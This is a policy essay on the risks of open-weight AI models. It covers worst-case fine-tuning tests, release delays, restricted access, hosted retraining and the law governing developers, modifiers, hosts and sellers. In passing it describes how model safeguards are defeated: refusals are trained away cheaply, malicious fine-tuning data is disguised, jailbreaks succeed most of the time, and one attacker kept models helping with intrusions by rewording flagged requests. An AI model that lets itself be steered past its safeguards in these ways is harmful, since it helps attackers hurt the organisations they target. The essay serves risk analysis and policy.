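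An article in Lawfare urges governments to concentrate on strengthening computer systems instead of trying to keep such models from criminals. Delaying the next release would help with that work too, because it would give people more time to repair the hospital's systems.

In biology, where defences take years to build, defenders also have less to gain from open weights. Defensive work, such as developing vaccines and detecting outbreaks, takes place mostly in institutions that a developer could identify and vet, so a restricted service would preserve much of the benefit. Attackers gain the most from the privacy that open weights provide. The main uncertainty is whether current models can give an unskilled person effective help. If they can, wide access favours the attacker much more than it does in hacking; otherwise, removing the refusals adds little danger for now.

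## Do testing, delay and restricted access work?

Some developers have tried compromises between withholding a capable model and publishing it without conditions. Before releasing the weights of its open model, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. Z.ai held its weights back for about two weeks, and Anthropic sold one version of a model to the public while keeping a less restricted version for vetted customers. Developers of closed models also let customers retrain them without handing over the weights. These measures might prevent misuse or only delay it, though a delay can be valuable if defenders use the time.

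### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers of earlier open models mostly estimated the danger by counting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that these counts describe only the released version, which an attacker can change. Their study for OpenAI measured how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the company's two open models.

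They imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they first retrained the model until it refused almost nothing, and found that it kept its general abilities. They then tried to make it as good as possible at biology, giving it a web browser, and separately at hacking.

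The biology training raised the model's scores on many tests, partly because the model no longer refused and partly because it had become more capable. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on one of four in-house tests and lower on the other three. On four further tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the two models did about equally well on average.

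Training the model on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions barely changed its score on a harder set. In five simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack without hints. The model failed mostly for mundane reasons, such as wasting time or abandoning a promising approach too early.

An attacker can also run a model on the same task many times. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each of the hardest puzzles to solve three-quarters of them. Someone searching public code for flaws could tolerate that many failures, but an intruder on a live network would probably attract attention long before then.

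OpenAI used the results to judge whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss up to the company's "High" level of danger in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach "High". The company also found that on most biology tests, some other open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

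The evidence for the first conclusion is indirect. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, but the study used written tests, not novices in a laboratory. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", and the retrained gpt-oss did no better than o3 overall. If the company had misjudged o3, it would probably have misjudged gpt-oss too. The margin for error was also small, because OpenAI already treated ChatGPT Agent, launched the month before, as "High" in biology.

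The second conclusion applies to gpt-oss as OpenAI released it. The version retrained for harm was generally the best open model at biology, and on SecureBio's tests it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. OpenAI had not retrained its rivals' models in the same way, so this comparison probably exaggerates the lead. Still, an attacker would use the retrained version, so its score matters more than the original's.

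Small increases in danger can add up over several releases, which was Mowshowitz's objection to comparing gpt-oss with existing models. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous ability, and developers may publish any model that scores no more than four points higher. After five releases the best open model could score 60 without any developer having broken the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves, and recommend that developers consider a model's total danger as well as the danger it adds. OpenAI's first question is about total danger, and a fixed limit of 50 would stop the third release in this example.

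GLM-5.3 raised the baseline against which new models' hacking ability is compared. In Z.ai's tests, it scored 22 points higher on ExploitBench than Kimi K3, so a developer comparing the two before release would have seen a large increase. Since August 2026, another developer could release an equally capable model and truthfully report no increase. That argument is sensible for the second model, but it makes the first developer's decision to release much more important than everyone else's.

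GLM-5.3 also suggests that extra training can add more to hacking ability than it did for gpt-oss. Z.ai built the model on the same base as GLM-5.2, and further training alone more than doubled its ExploitBench score. The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public since June. A worst-case test of that model would have missed most of the danger unless the testers could match Z.ai's training methods. Few attackers could have matched those methods either, but another well-funded developer might have.

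Testing prevents misuse only if the developer withholds a model that fails. Gpt-oss passed, so its release doesn't show whether OpenAI would have withheld a model that failed. The result also depended on how much capability testers could draw out of the model in 2025. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, and that further training on biology texts might have made the model more capable. Attackers can keep improving their methods as long as copies of the weights exist.

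### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai wanted to make GLM-5.3 better at finding flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them grew more than the company intended. According to *GLM-5.3*, the model card published with the weights, hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai therefore launched the model through its own service on 14 August 2026 and promised to release the weights in about two weeks.

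Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. He saw the delay as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks of open weights. Concordia AI later wrote its risk framework with Z.ai, so it is not a neutral observer. Still, the delay was at least a public admission that some models need checking before their weights are released.

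Sources disagree about when the delay ended. Z.ai's schedule pointed to about 28 August, but *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian technology company noze, says the weights appeared on 25 August. Hugging Face lets developers prepare a page privately, so Z.ai may have uploaded the files on the 25th and made them public later. The delay therefore lasted 11 to 14 days.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a version less than half the size of the main model, while the main model's weights were still under review. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash about 441,000 times and the main model about 94,000 times, according to noze. Flash may be much worse at hacking, but it is easier to run, and sellers were offering an uncensored version by November.

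#### What the review covered

Z.ai said it would use the two weeks to complete security assessments and strengthen the model's safeguards. It gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, and planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions on its service for verified users. The company also described three protections: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks.

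Of these, only the refusal training is part of the released weights, and anyone who downloads the model gets its hacking skills without applying to be a verified user. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over how people changed or used the model after release.

The model card doesn't describe what the security review tested, what it found or what Z.ai changed as a result. It gives much more detail about performance, with long notes on how the company ran each benchmark, including the steps it took to stop the model from cheating. Without similar notes on the review, outsiders can't tell whether Z.ai fixed a serious problem or only waited.

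The refusal training may have become stricter. At least one user complained that GLM-5.3 refused more than GLM-5.2, and another replied that this didn't matter with open weights. But Anthropic's researchers got past the released model's safeguards at least 64% of the time with simple techniques, so whatever Z.ai changed would do little to hinder a determined attacker.

Z.ai did add a condition to the licence. Companies that offer the model as a service must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use if they and their affiliates take in more than $10 billion over twelve months. noze points out that Z.ai alone decides what the review covers. The condition could affect the largest cloud companies, which have reputations to protect and staff to watch for misuse, but it doesn't apply to a startup like Abliteration. Flash has an ordinary open-source licence without the condition.

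#### What two weeks bought

Gizmodo reported that Abliteration launched its altered version on Monday 31 August. The launch came between three and six days after the weights appeared, depending on which release date is right. If the altered version took that long to make, Z.ai's pause protected the public for longer than its safeguards did.

The pause still had some value. According to Axios, more than 1,000 of the flaws Z.ai reported finding were of critical or high severity, about four for each of the 269 software projects involved. A project with paid staff might fix four flaws in two weeks, especially if it had learned of them before the launch. Volunteers might not, and many users would install the fixes late or never.

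Z.ai also offered to scan the code of open-source projects with one of its models. It presented the release as a way to give smaller teams the kind of help that Anthropic offered selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Scanning code is a reasonable use of a delay, and it could continue after the release. But attackers were also preparing. In the week of the launch, researchers at Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. Attackers who already have such software can adopt a new model quickly.

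On 17 August, while Z.ai was still withholding the weights, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, so it had a commercial reason to give this warning. OpenAI also had little to offer people who would have to defend themselves two weeks later, unless it was willing to give them its own models.

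A delay would help more if it lasted until defenders had reached some goal, such as fixing the most serious flaws in widely used programs, rather than until a date announced in advance. That would be harder on the developer, since a rival might publish first. For GLM-5.3, the delay gave defenders two weeks at most. It could have prevented misuse only if the review could have stopped the release, and Z.ai has not said what result would have stopped it.

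### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the June suspension

Anthropic chose a more lasting restriction. In June 2026 it offered Claude Fable 5 to the public with strict safeguards on hacking, and gave vetted organisations Mythos 5, the same model with some of those safeguards removed. Both groups used the model through services that could cut them off, and neither received the weights, so a careless customer could misuse Mythos 5 but not publish it.

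At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals from using Fable or Mythos, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The order tested how quickly such a model could be withdrawn. Willison (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the letter "did not provide specific details" of the security concern. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had used its power over exports.

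The order allowed Americans to keep using the models, but they lost access too. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Meanwhile, Z.ai was launching a new open model:

- On 12 June Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- On 13 June Z.ai offered GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers.
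- On 16 June Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2.
- On 26 June the US government allowed some government organisations to use Mythos 5 again.
- On 30 June the government lifted the controls.
- On 1 July Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable 5.

*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* and other accounts that date GLM-5.2 to the day after the suspension refer to its launch to subscribers. Dataconomy distinguishes that launch from the release of the weights, which CAISI (2026) dates to 16 June. Z.ai can't have built the model in response to the suspension, because training takes far longer than a day. It could have timed the launch around the suspension, and it certainly used the suspension to promote the model.

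#### What Anthropic could repair

The government's concern involved a report by Amazon researchers that described a technique for getting past Fable 5's safeguards. Before the model returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, according to The Free Press Journal. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, an older model. Anthropic said CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were that strong, shutting down the whole service over one technique may have been an overreaction.

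If a filter blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But Anthropic could notice the roughly 99 blocked requests and close the account. If someone attacks an open model's safeguards on a private machine, nobody else sees the failed attempts.

The repair also reached every user at once, which is impossible once people have downloaded a model's weights. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, so its findings could help defenders prepare but came too late to affect who had the model.

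#### What withdrawal could not do

Hacking tools were still available after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were switched off. GLM-5.2 was worse than Mythos 5 at hacking but closer to it at routine programming. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes GLM-5.2 as a rival to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for work done by AI agents, at roughly half the cost. Criminals could switch to it, as could customers who had lost access to Fable 5.

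Withdrawal therefore works best against abilities that only closed models have. In June no open model could match Mythos 5 at hacking, so the suspension kept its most dangerous skills from people who might have misused them. It also took the model away from the defenders Anthropic had vetted. But Uren argues that ordinary hacking no longer needs a leading model.

A provider also has to notice misuse before stopping it. Uren describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. The hacker was not especially skilled and often gave the models only vague instructions. The security firm OALABS learned of the attacks after someone gave it a copy of the hacker's files.

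In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request, stressed that the work was authorised, and carried on. Closing accounts at the first flag would have ended these attacks much sooner, but it would also have locked out many honest security testers, whose requests can look exactly the same.

Uren concludes that nobody can distinguish criminal hacking from legitimate testing without knowing the user's purpose. This is a good argument against relying on filters, but it also supports Anthropic's arrangement for Mythos 5. A company that vets its customers can ask who they are and whose systems they have permission to test. The hacker in Addis Ababa would have found it much harder to pass such a check than to reword a request. Vetting every customer would be slow and expensive, so Anthropic vets only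 those who want the less restricted model.

The US government seems to favour similar arrangements. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that it also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Small companies and volunteers have good reason to dislike this, because vetting tends to favour organisations that the provider already knows. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it made the same complaint about Mythos 5.

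Restricted access gains much more time than Z.ai's delay did, almost five months in the case of Mythos Preview. If the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured holds for Mythos 5, an open equivalent would appear between October 2026 and January 2027. After that, restricting Mythos 5 will still prevent misuse of that model, but attackers will be able to get the same ability from the open equivalent.

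### Retraining a closed model

Some businesses want open weights mainly to adapt a model to their own work. They can often do this without the weights, because several developers of closed models let customers upload examples, retrain the model on them and use the result through the developer's service.

Letting customers fine-tune a model also gives them a way to weaken its safeguards, as Qi and colleagues showed with an OpenAI model in 2023. A provider can reject obviously harmful training data, but a clever customer may disguise it. If each example looks innocent by itself, inspecting them one at a time won't reveal the purpose of the training. Wallace and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on this problem, *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, by Halawi and colleagues.

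Besides screening the examples, providers can test the retrained model before the customer uses it and compare its refusals with the original's. They can also run the same filters on its answers as on any other model's. These filters are separate from the model, so they still work even if the customer trains away every refusal. Providers can also limit retraining to vetted customers, or refuse to offer it for their most dangerous models.

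A retrained model that gets past all these checks is still on the provider's machines. When the provider discovers the misuse, it can delete the model, close the account and search for other customers who uploaded similar examples. This doesn't undo the harm, and the case of the hacker in Addis Ababa shows how long a provider can fail to notice. But the customer has no copy of the altered model to publish for others to use.

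Hosted retraining can therefore prevent some misuse, at least until an equally capable open model appears. It suits a firm that wants a model to write in its house style or handle its paperwork, but it is much less attractive to a hospital that needs privacy or to researchers who need the weights. It also leaves customers dependent on the provider and its government. If a firm had retrained a version of Fable 5 before 12 June, it would have lost that version along with the original.

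## Can the law reach those who publish, host and sell modified models?

In June 2026 the US government cut off every user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by writing a letter to one company. It couldn't do the same with a modified open model. One company publishes the weights, somebody else removes the refusals, a website stores the result, a host runs it on hardware that may belong to a cloud provider, and a customer types the request. They may be in different countries. Most of the rules in force or under debate in late 2026 apply to the original developer, which usually has the most money but can do very little once the weights are published.

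### Developers in the United States

No federal law requires a developer to build safeguards into a model. An executive order of 2 June told agencies to set up a voluntary safety review of powerful models before release, and the administration introduced one in August. It exempts open models, for which a check before release matters most. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering models made by US companies, while Gizmodo says it covers all open models. The difference matters little, since Chinese developers are unlikely to volunteer for an American review.

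California's SB 53, in force since January, is stricter. According to the definitions on CounselStack, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and sets a higher tier for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers in that tier have to publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require similar frameworks and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A developer can publish a framework without showing that its model would be safe if someone removed its refusals.

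Congress has more ambitious proposals. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose sponsors include Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, also starts at 10²⁶ operations. Every developer above that threshold would have to publish a report on a model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments by the time it deploys the model. Because the bill lists releasing weights as a "substantial modification", a developer that first ran a model as a closed service, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, would generally have to publish a second report when it released the weights.

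Richer developers would have further duties. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual outside audit. If a developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a licensed organisation would continuously assess whether its precautions were adequate. Violations could cost $1 million a day.

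The bill also partly addresses the problem that each release raises the baseline for the next. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get "from a source other than a foundation model", so a developer couldn't excuse a dangerous open model by pointing to another company's model. But another clause counts help with a weapon only if that help "is not publicly available", and a developer could argue that an existing open model makes it publicly available. Congress would have to resolve this conflict before anyone could rely on the rule.

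Two House members introduced a different bill on the same day, 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports a revenue threshold of $500 million and fines of up to $20 million a day.

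Read literally, that duty would stop a covered company from publishing weights at all, because nobody can shut down a downloaded copy. The department must consider how companies make their weights available when it decides which ones to cover, but the bill doesn't say whether open release should count for or against an exemption. Ted Lieu, one of the sponsors, seems to have had closed models in mind. In August, his office quoted him as saying that "advanced closed-weight models" were already breaking into other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

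Neither bill appears close to passing. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action between the bill's referral to two House committees in July and early September. OpenAI endorsed the bill that month, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). In October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee was still at the stage of publishing principles, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

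### Export controls

The Commerce Department could act against Anthropic under its existing power to control exports. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that such controls can still reduce the risk from open models, but only at the right chokepoints.

Publishing model weights has been a gap in the law. In January 2025 the Biden administration wrote an export rule for the weights of some closed models, but Gomes points out that it excluded published weights. Export licences control who may receive something, so they make little sense for a file that anyone can download. The government never enforced the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November.

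Chips are a better chokepoint, because a developer needs many of them. The November rule requires a licence for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent company is in one of those countries. The rule could delay the successor to GLM-5.3, but it does not affect the copies of GLM-5.3 that people already have.

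Export controls might also cover hosted access to a model, but the law is unsettled. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* asks whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends a prompt to its model and gets a reply. If so, the Commerce Department may already be able to act against an American company that sells access to an altered model. Published software generally falls outside export rules, but Abliteration keeps its altered weights private, so it may not qualify for that exclusion. A letter like Anthropic's could then force it to check every customer's nationality or switch the model off.

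A model's replies may also be a legal problem for its host. Just Security argues that leading models can probably generate technical information that existing defence and dual-use export rules control. But those rules were designed for known parties exchanging particular documents, and a host that doesn't store its customers' prompts would have trouble knowing that it had broken them.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, calls the June letter "standardless". A government that can shut down a reckless seller overnight without explaining its reasons can do the same to a careful company it dislikes. The FRONTIER Act would limit this power by making its own emergency orders the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier developer over an imminent catastrophe, but that limit would not protect a small host that had never trained a frontier model.

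### Whether publishing weights is speech

Any American rule against publishing weights would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In the 1990s, federal courts began to treat the source code of encryption programs as speech, partly because programmers use code to explain ideas to one another. Nobody reads weights for ideas, and Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that they mainly work as instructions for a machine.

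*Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) starts from the model's answers instead. Barthold argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and shape guardrails. If adding a guardrail is an editorial choice, removing one presumably is too, so the argument would help Abliteration as much as Anthropic.

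It would help less with a seller that knowingly assists crime. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers, after the publisher conceded for the purposes of the case that it meant to assist criminals. A company that markets its model to security testers has not made that concession.

Courts have not settled whether model weights are speech. Even so, Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. This is sensible, because otherwise a court could strike down the whole system years after companies and regulators began relying on it.

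The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. A censor must decide quickly and go to court to justify a ban, and the court must rule promptly. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders fall short of these requirements. Commerce could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. Until the department issued a final order, courts could hear only claims that the law itself was unconstitutional. A developer could ask the department for a hearing but would have to bring any lawsuit itself. This procedure might be acceptable for a dangerous machine, but if weights are speech, it is probably the weakest part of the bill.

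### Developers in Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, including foreign ones that offer their models in the EU. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Open models get a partial exemption. A developer doesn't have to prepare technical documents for regulators or for companies that build on the model if it releases the weights under a free and open-source licence and publishes information about the model's design and use. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. Under Commission guidance from July 2025, a model doesn't qualify for the exemption if its licence sets conditions based on the size of the user. This probably rules out GLM-5.3, because Z.ai requires its largest commercial users to pass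 a review.

The exemption also doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers have to test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents, even if the licence is fully open. The Commission can demand that a developer withdraw or recall a model, but a recall can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

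Efficient models could slip under these thresholds. Many large open models use only part of their network for each token, and the rule of thumb for training compute counts only that part. A model that uses 40 billion weights per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

This is below the European threshold and about a fourteenth of the Californian one. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk on other grounds. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the American threshold but not lower it, so the law would miss a growing number of dangerous models as training became more efficient.

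China's government has more direct power over the developers that matter most. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) has no doubt that the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by legal means or otherwise. Webster infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Days after the article appeared, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which could build browser attacks, so officials apparently did not consider that model an unacceptable risk either.

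The Chinese government wants both openness and control, and hasn't decided how to balance them. Open models bring Chinese companies attention, investment and foreign users, and they undercut expensive American rivals. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, which some observers took as a promise of continued openness. Webster points out that the next of Xi's four points demanded security and control.

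Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end this, because people in China go online through several layers of identity checks and the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests seem more likely to do so. But the world would then be relying on Beijing to respond to harm to China, which might come well after harm to other countries.

China's rules for public AI services also apply mainly to services offered inside the country. They make it hard for a Chinese host to sell an uncensored model to Chinese customers, but they have little effect on a company in California that downloads the same weights.

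### People who alter the weights

Removing a model's refusals makes it more dangerous but takes very little computing power, so laws that measure training compute rarely apply. The clearest example is the Commission's 2025 guidance, under which someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

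Take the model from an earlier example, with 100 billion weights and 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations of training. A third of that is 4 × 10²⁴. Suppose someone removes its refusals by fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, or a million tokens in all. By the same rule of thumb, that takes

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁶ = 6 × 10¹⁷ operations.

The modifier could repeat this more than six million times before reaching the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues retrained a model on 305 million tokens to try to restore filtered knowledge, and even doing that here would use about 1/22,000 of the threshold amount. The gap is similar in money. If the original training cost $100 million, a third of that would be about $33 million, while removing GLM-5.3's safeguards cost about $1,200.

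The Commission set the threshold so high because thousands of companies fine-tune models for harmless purposes, and a low one would burden them with paperwork. Its guidance describes the figure as indicative, so the Commission could add a test based on risk. For instance, a rule might apply to anyone who deliberately removes safeguards from a systemic-risk model and offers the result commercially. That would cover Abliteration but not a law firm that weakened some refusals by accident.

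American proposals have a similar gap. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would apply to models made by modifying the weights of the model named in the order. But it would bind only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. An order naming Z.ai's model would therefore apply to Abliteration's modified version, but it would not bind Abliteration unless the two companies were cooperating.

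The bill could make the gap harder to fill. It would stop states from imposing new rules on AI developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. For this purpose, it defines a developer as anyone who "produces, trains, or owns" a model. Under that wording, a company like Abliteration would count as a developer and be exempt from the new state rules, while being too small for most of the federal duties. States could still regulate a host that only runs other people's models.

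Developers can also use licences to restrict what people do with their models. Meta forbids certain uses of its models, and conditions like these are one reason Lawfare concluded that Llama 3.2 did not meet the standard definition of open source. But a licence works only if the developer finds the violation and sues, and it isn't clear that copyright protects a model's weights, which are numbers produced by a training program. Many open models also come with licences that allow anyone to change and sell them, so doing so doesn't breach the licence. GLM-5.3's licence has a special condition, but it applies only once revenue reaches $10 billion.

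### Liability for harm

Product liability depends on risk rather than computing power, so it suits modified models better. The EU's Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including software that customers use online, and an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. That exemption would probably cover a hobbyist sharing a modified model, but not a company charging $5 per million tokens.

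Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then sells it is treated as its manufacturer. A change can count as substantial if it increases the danger and the original maker did not foresee it in its risk assessment. A careful developer that tested its model with refusals removed has foreseen that change, so a modifier could argue that the change was not substantial and that the original developer should pay. Courts would probably resist this argument because it would penalize careful testing, but the text does not rule it out.

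Victims would still have to connect the harm to the model, which is hard when a criminal has run it privately. A seller could also argue that its model worked as advertised and so was not defective, though the directive protects the public as well as customers. A startup that contributed to a billion-dollar attack couldn't pay the damages unless the law also required insurance.

American law is less settled and differs between states. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability case over a teenager's death go forward against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. But that chatbot had been talking to the teenager who died. When a customer deliberately uses a product to attack someone else, American courts often hold the customer responsible and not the supplier. The duty of care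 in the Senate draft might change this, depending on whether it covers companies that alter models as well as those that train them.

### Download sites

A site that hosts modified models can make them much harder to find, but it has little legal reason to do so. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most civil claims over what their users post, and it may well cover uploaded models. The EU's Digital Services Act requires a site to act on illegal material once someone reports it. But a modified model isn't illegal merely because it doesn't refuse harmful requests, so a report would often not oblige the site to remove it.

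That leaves the site's own policy. In October 2026 Hugging Face removed one altered copy of GLM-5.3 and left others up. Removing a single copy inconveniences its uploader more than its users, who can download another. A consistent policy would have more effect, but the site would need some way to recognise altered models. If it banned the tag "abliterated", uploaders would stop using it. Testing every large upload for refusals would be more reliable, though it would also flag models that refused very little to begin with, such as GLM-5.2.

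Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face gives the site's owner conflicting incentives. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains when the site offers many models. But it also depends on the Commerce Department for export licences, which gives the government a way to press for removals without passing a law. Critics of the June letter would have the same objection to such pressure, especially since outsiders might not see it.

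### Companies that run models

Hosts are a more promising place for new duties. The counterterrorism organisation behind the July benchmark wants obligations to apply across the whole supply chain, and thinks hosts of altered models could carry out proportionate checks on customers who use them at scale. It also wants developers to try removing their own safeguards before release, publish the results, and restrict the release if the attempt succeeds and the model is highly capable.

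A host sees requests as they arrive, so a law could require it to verify customers who use a model's dangerous abilities, keep records for a fixed period, and investigate credible reports of misuse. Developers of closed models already do much of this.

Privacy is the best argument against keeping records of prompts, since thieves would want to steal those of security companies. The host could encrypt the records and release them only under a court order, or record who used the service and when without keeping the prompts. Less detailed records would be less useful to investigators, but still more useful than the token counts and error codes that Abliteration keeps by default.

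The rule would also work better if it applied to any model that shows dangerous abilities in testing and runs without effective filters, whether or not anyone had altered it. If it covered only models with their safeguards removed, hosts could switch to a model that had never refused many requests. Testing for dangerous abilities would also exempt small altered models that write violent fiction, which would make the rule easier to defend in court.

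Requiring customer checks also raises constitutional problems. If Barthold is right that people have a right to receive a model's answers, they may also have some right to receive them anonymously. A requirement limited to a few hazardous abilities would be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than one covering every conversation.

Cloud providers rent machines to the hosts. They know who their customers are, and the November export rule already requires some of them to check who owns those customers. But they usually can't see what a customer runs without inspecting private work, which most customers would rightly refuse to allow. The law could reasonably require providers to cut off a host that a court had found to be acting illegally. Requiring them to search for modified models would be much more intrusive, and the searches would probably miss most of those models.

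### Users

Prosecutors need no new law to charge someone who misuses a model, but they usually act after the harm is done. Breaking into computers, planning an attack and stealing money are crimes whatever tool someone uses, and American law also punishes teaching someone to make a bomb while knowing that the person intends to use it in a violent crime. Possessing an altered model is generally legal, and enforcing a ban on possession would mean searching private computers, as Mowshowitz observed in the debate over deepfakes.

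### What rules for sellers are worth

Rules for sellers could shrink the open market fairly quickly. Sellers need websites, customers and a way to take payment, so regulators can find them. They also seem to respond to pressure. Abliteration's models, for example, refuse to write about very few subjects, but one of them is child sexual abuse, on which criminal law is unusually strict.

People who already have the weights would be unaffected, and so would people willing to set up a model themselves. A competent criminal can afford the hardware. Lambert guesses that renting about 100 top-end chips costs $10,000 a day, or $100 per chip. If an altered model fits on eight of them, renting the hardware would cost $800 a day, or about $33 an hour.

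Weidmann and others who defend altered models could also argue that regulation would push customers towards foreign sellers or private copies, where nobody could monitor them. Honest security testers would have to fill in forms, and some would lose access because they were too small or unusual to pass the checks. These are real drawbacks, and the rules should at least give such testers a quick way to qualify.

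Abliteration, for one, doesn't store prompts by default, which weakens the objection about monitoring. Woodward also objected that the argument about determined criminals doesn't apply to everyone else. Many people who might misuse a model lack the skill to run a large one, or would lose interest if it took more than a credit card and a few minutes. An isolated person planning an attack may be in that group.

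So rules for sellers are probably worth having for large models with dangerous abilities, but hardly worth the trouble for small ones that anyone can run at home. The rules will become less useful as hardware gets cheaper and free tools get easier to use. They would protect the public most in the months after a powerful model's release, when few people can run it privately and defenders are still fixing the weaknesses it can exploit. No legislature can write a law that fast, so the rules would have to be in force before the weights are released.
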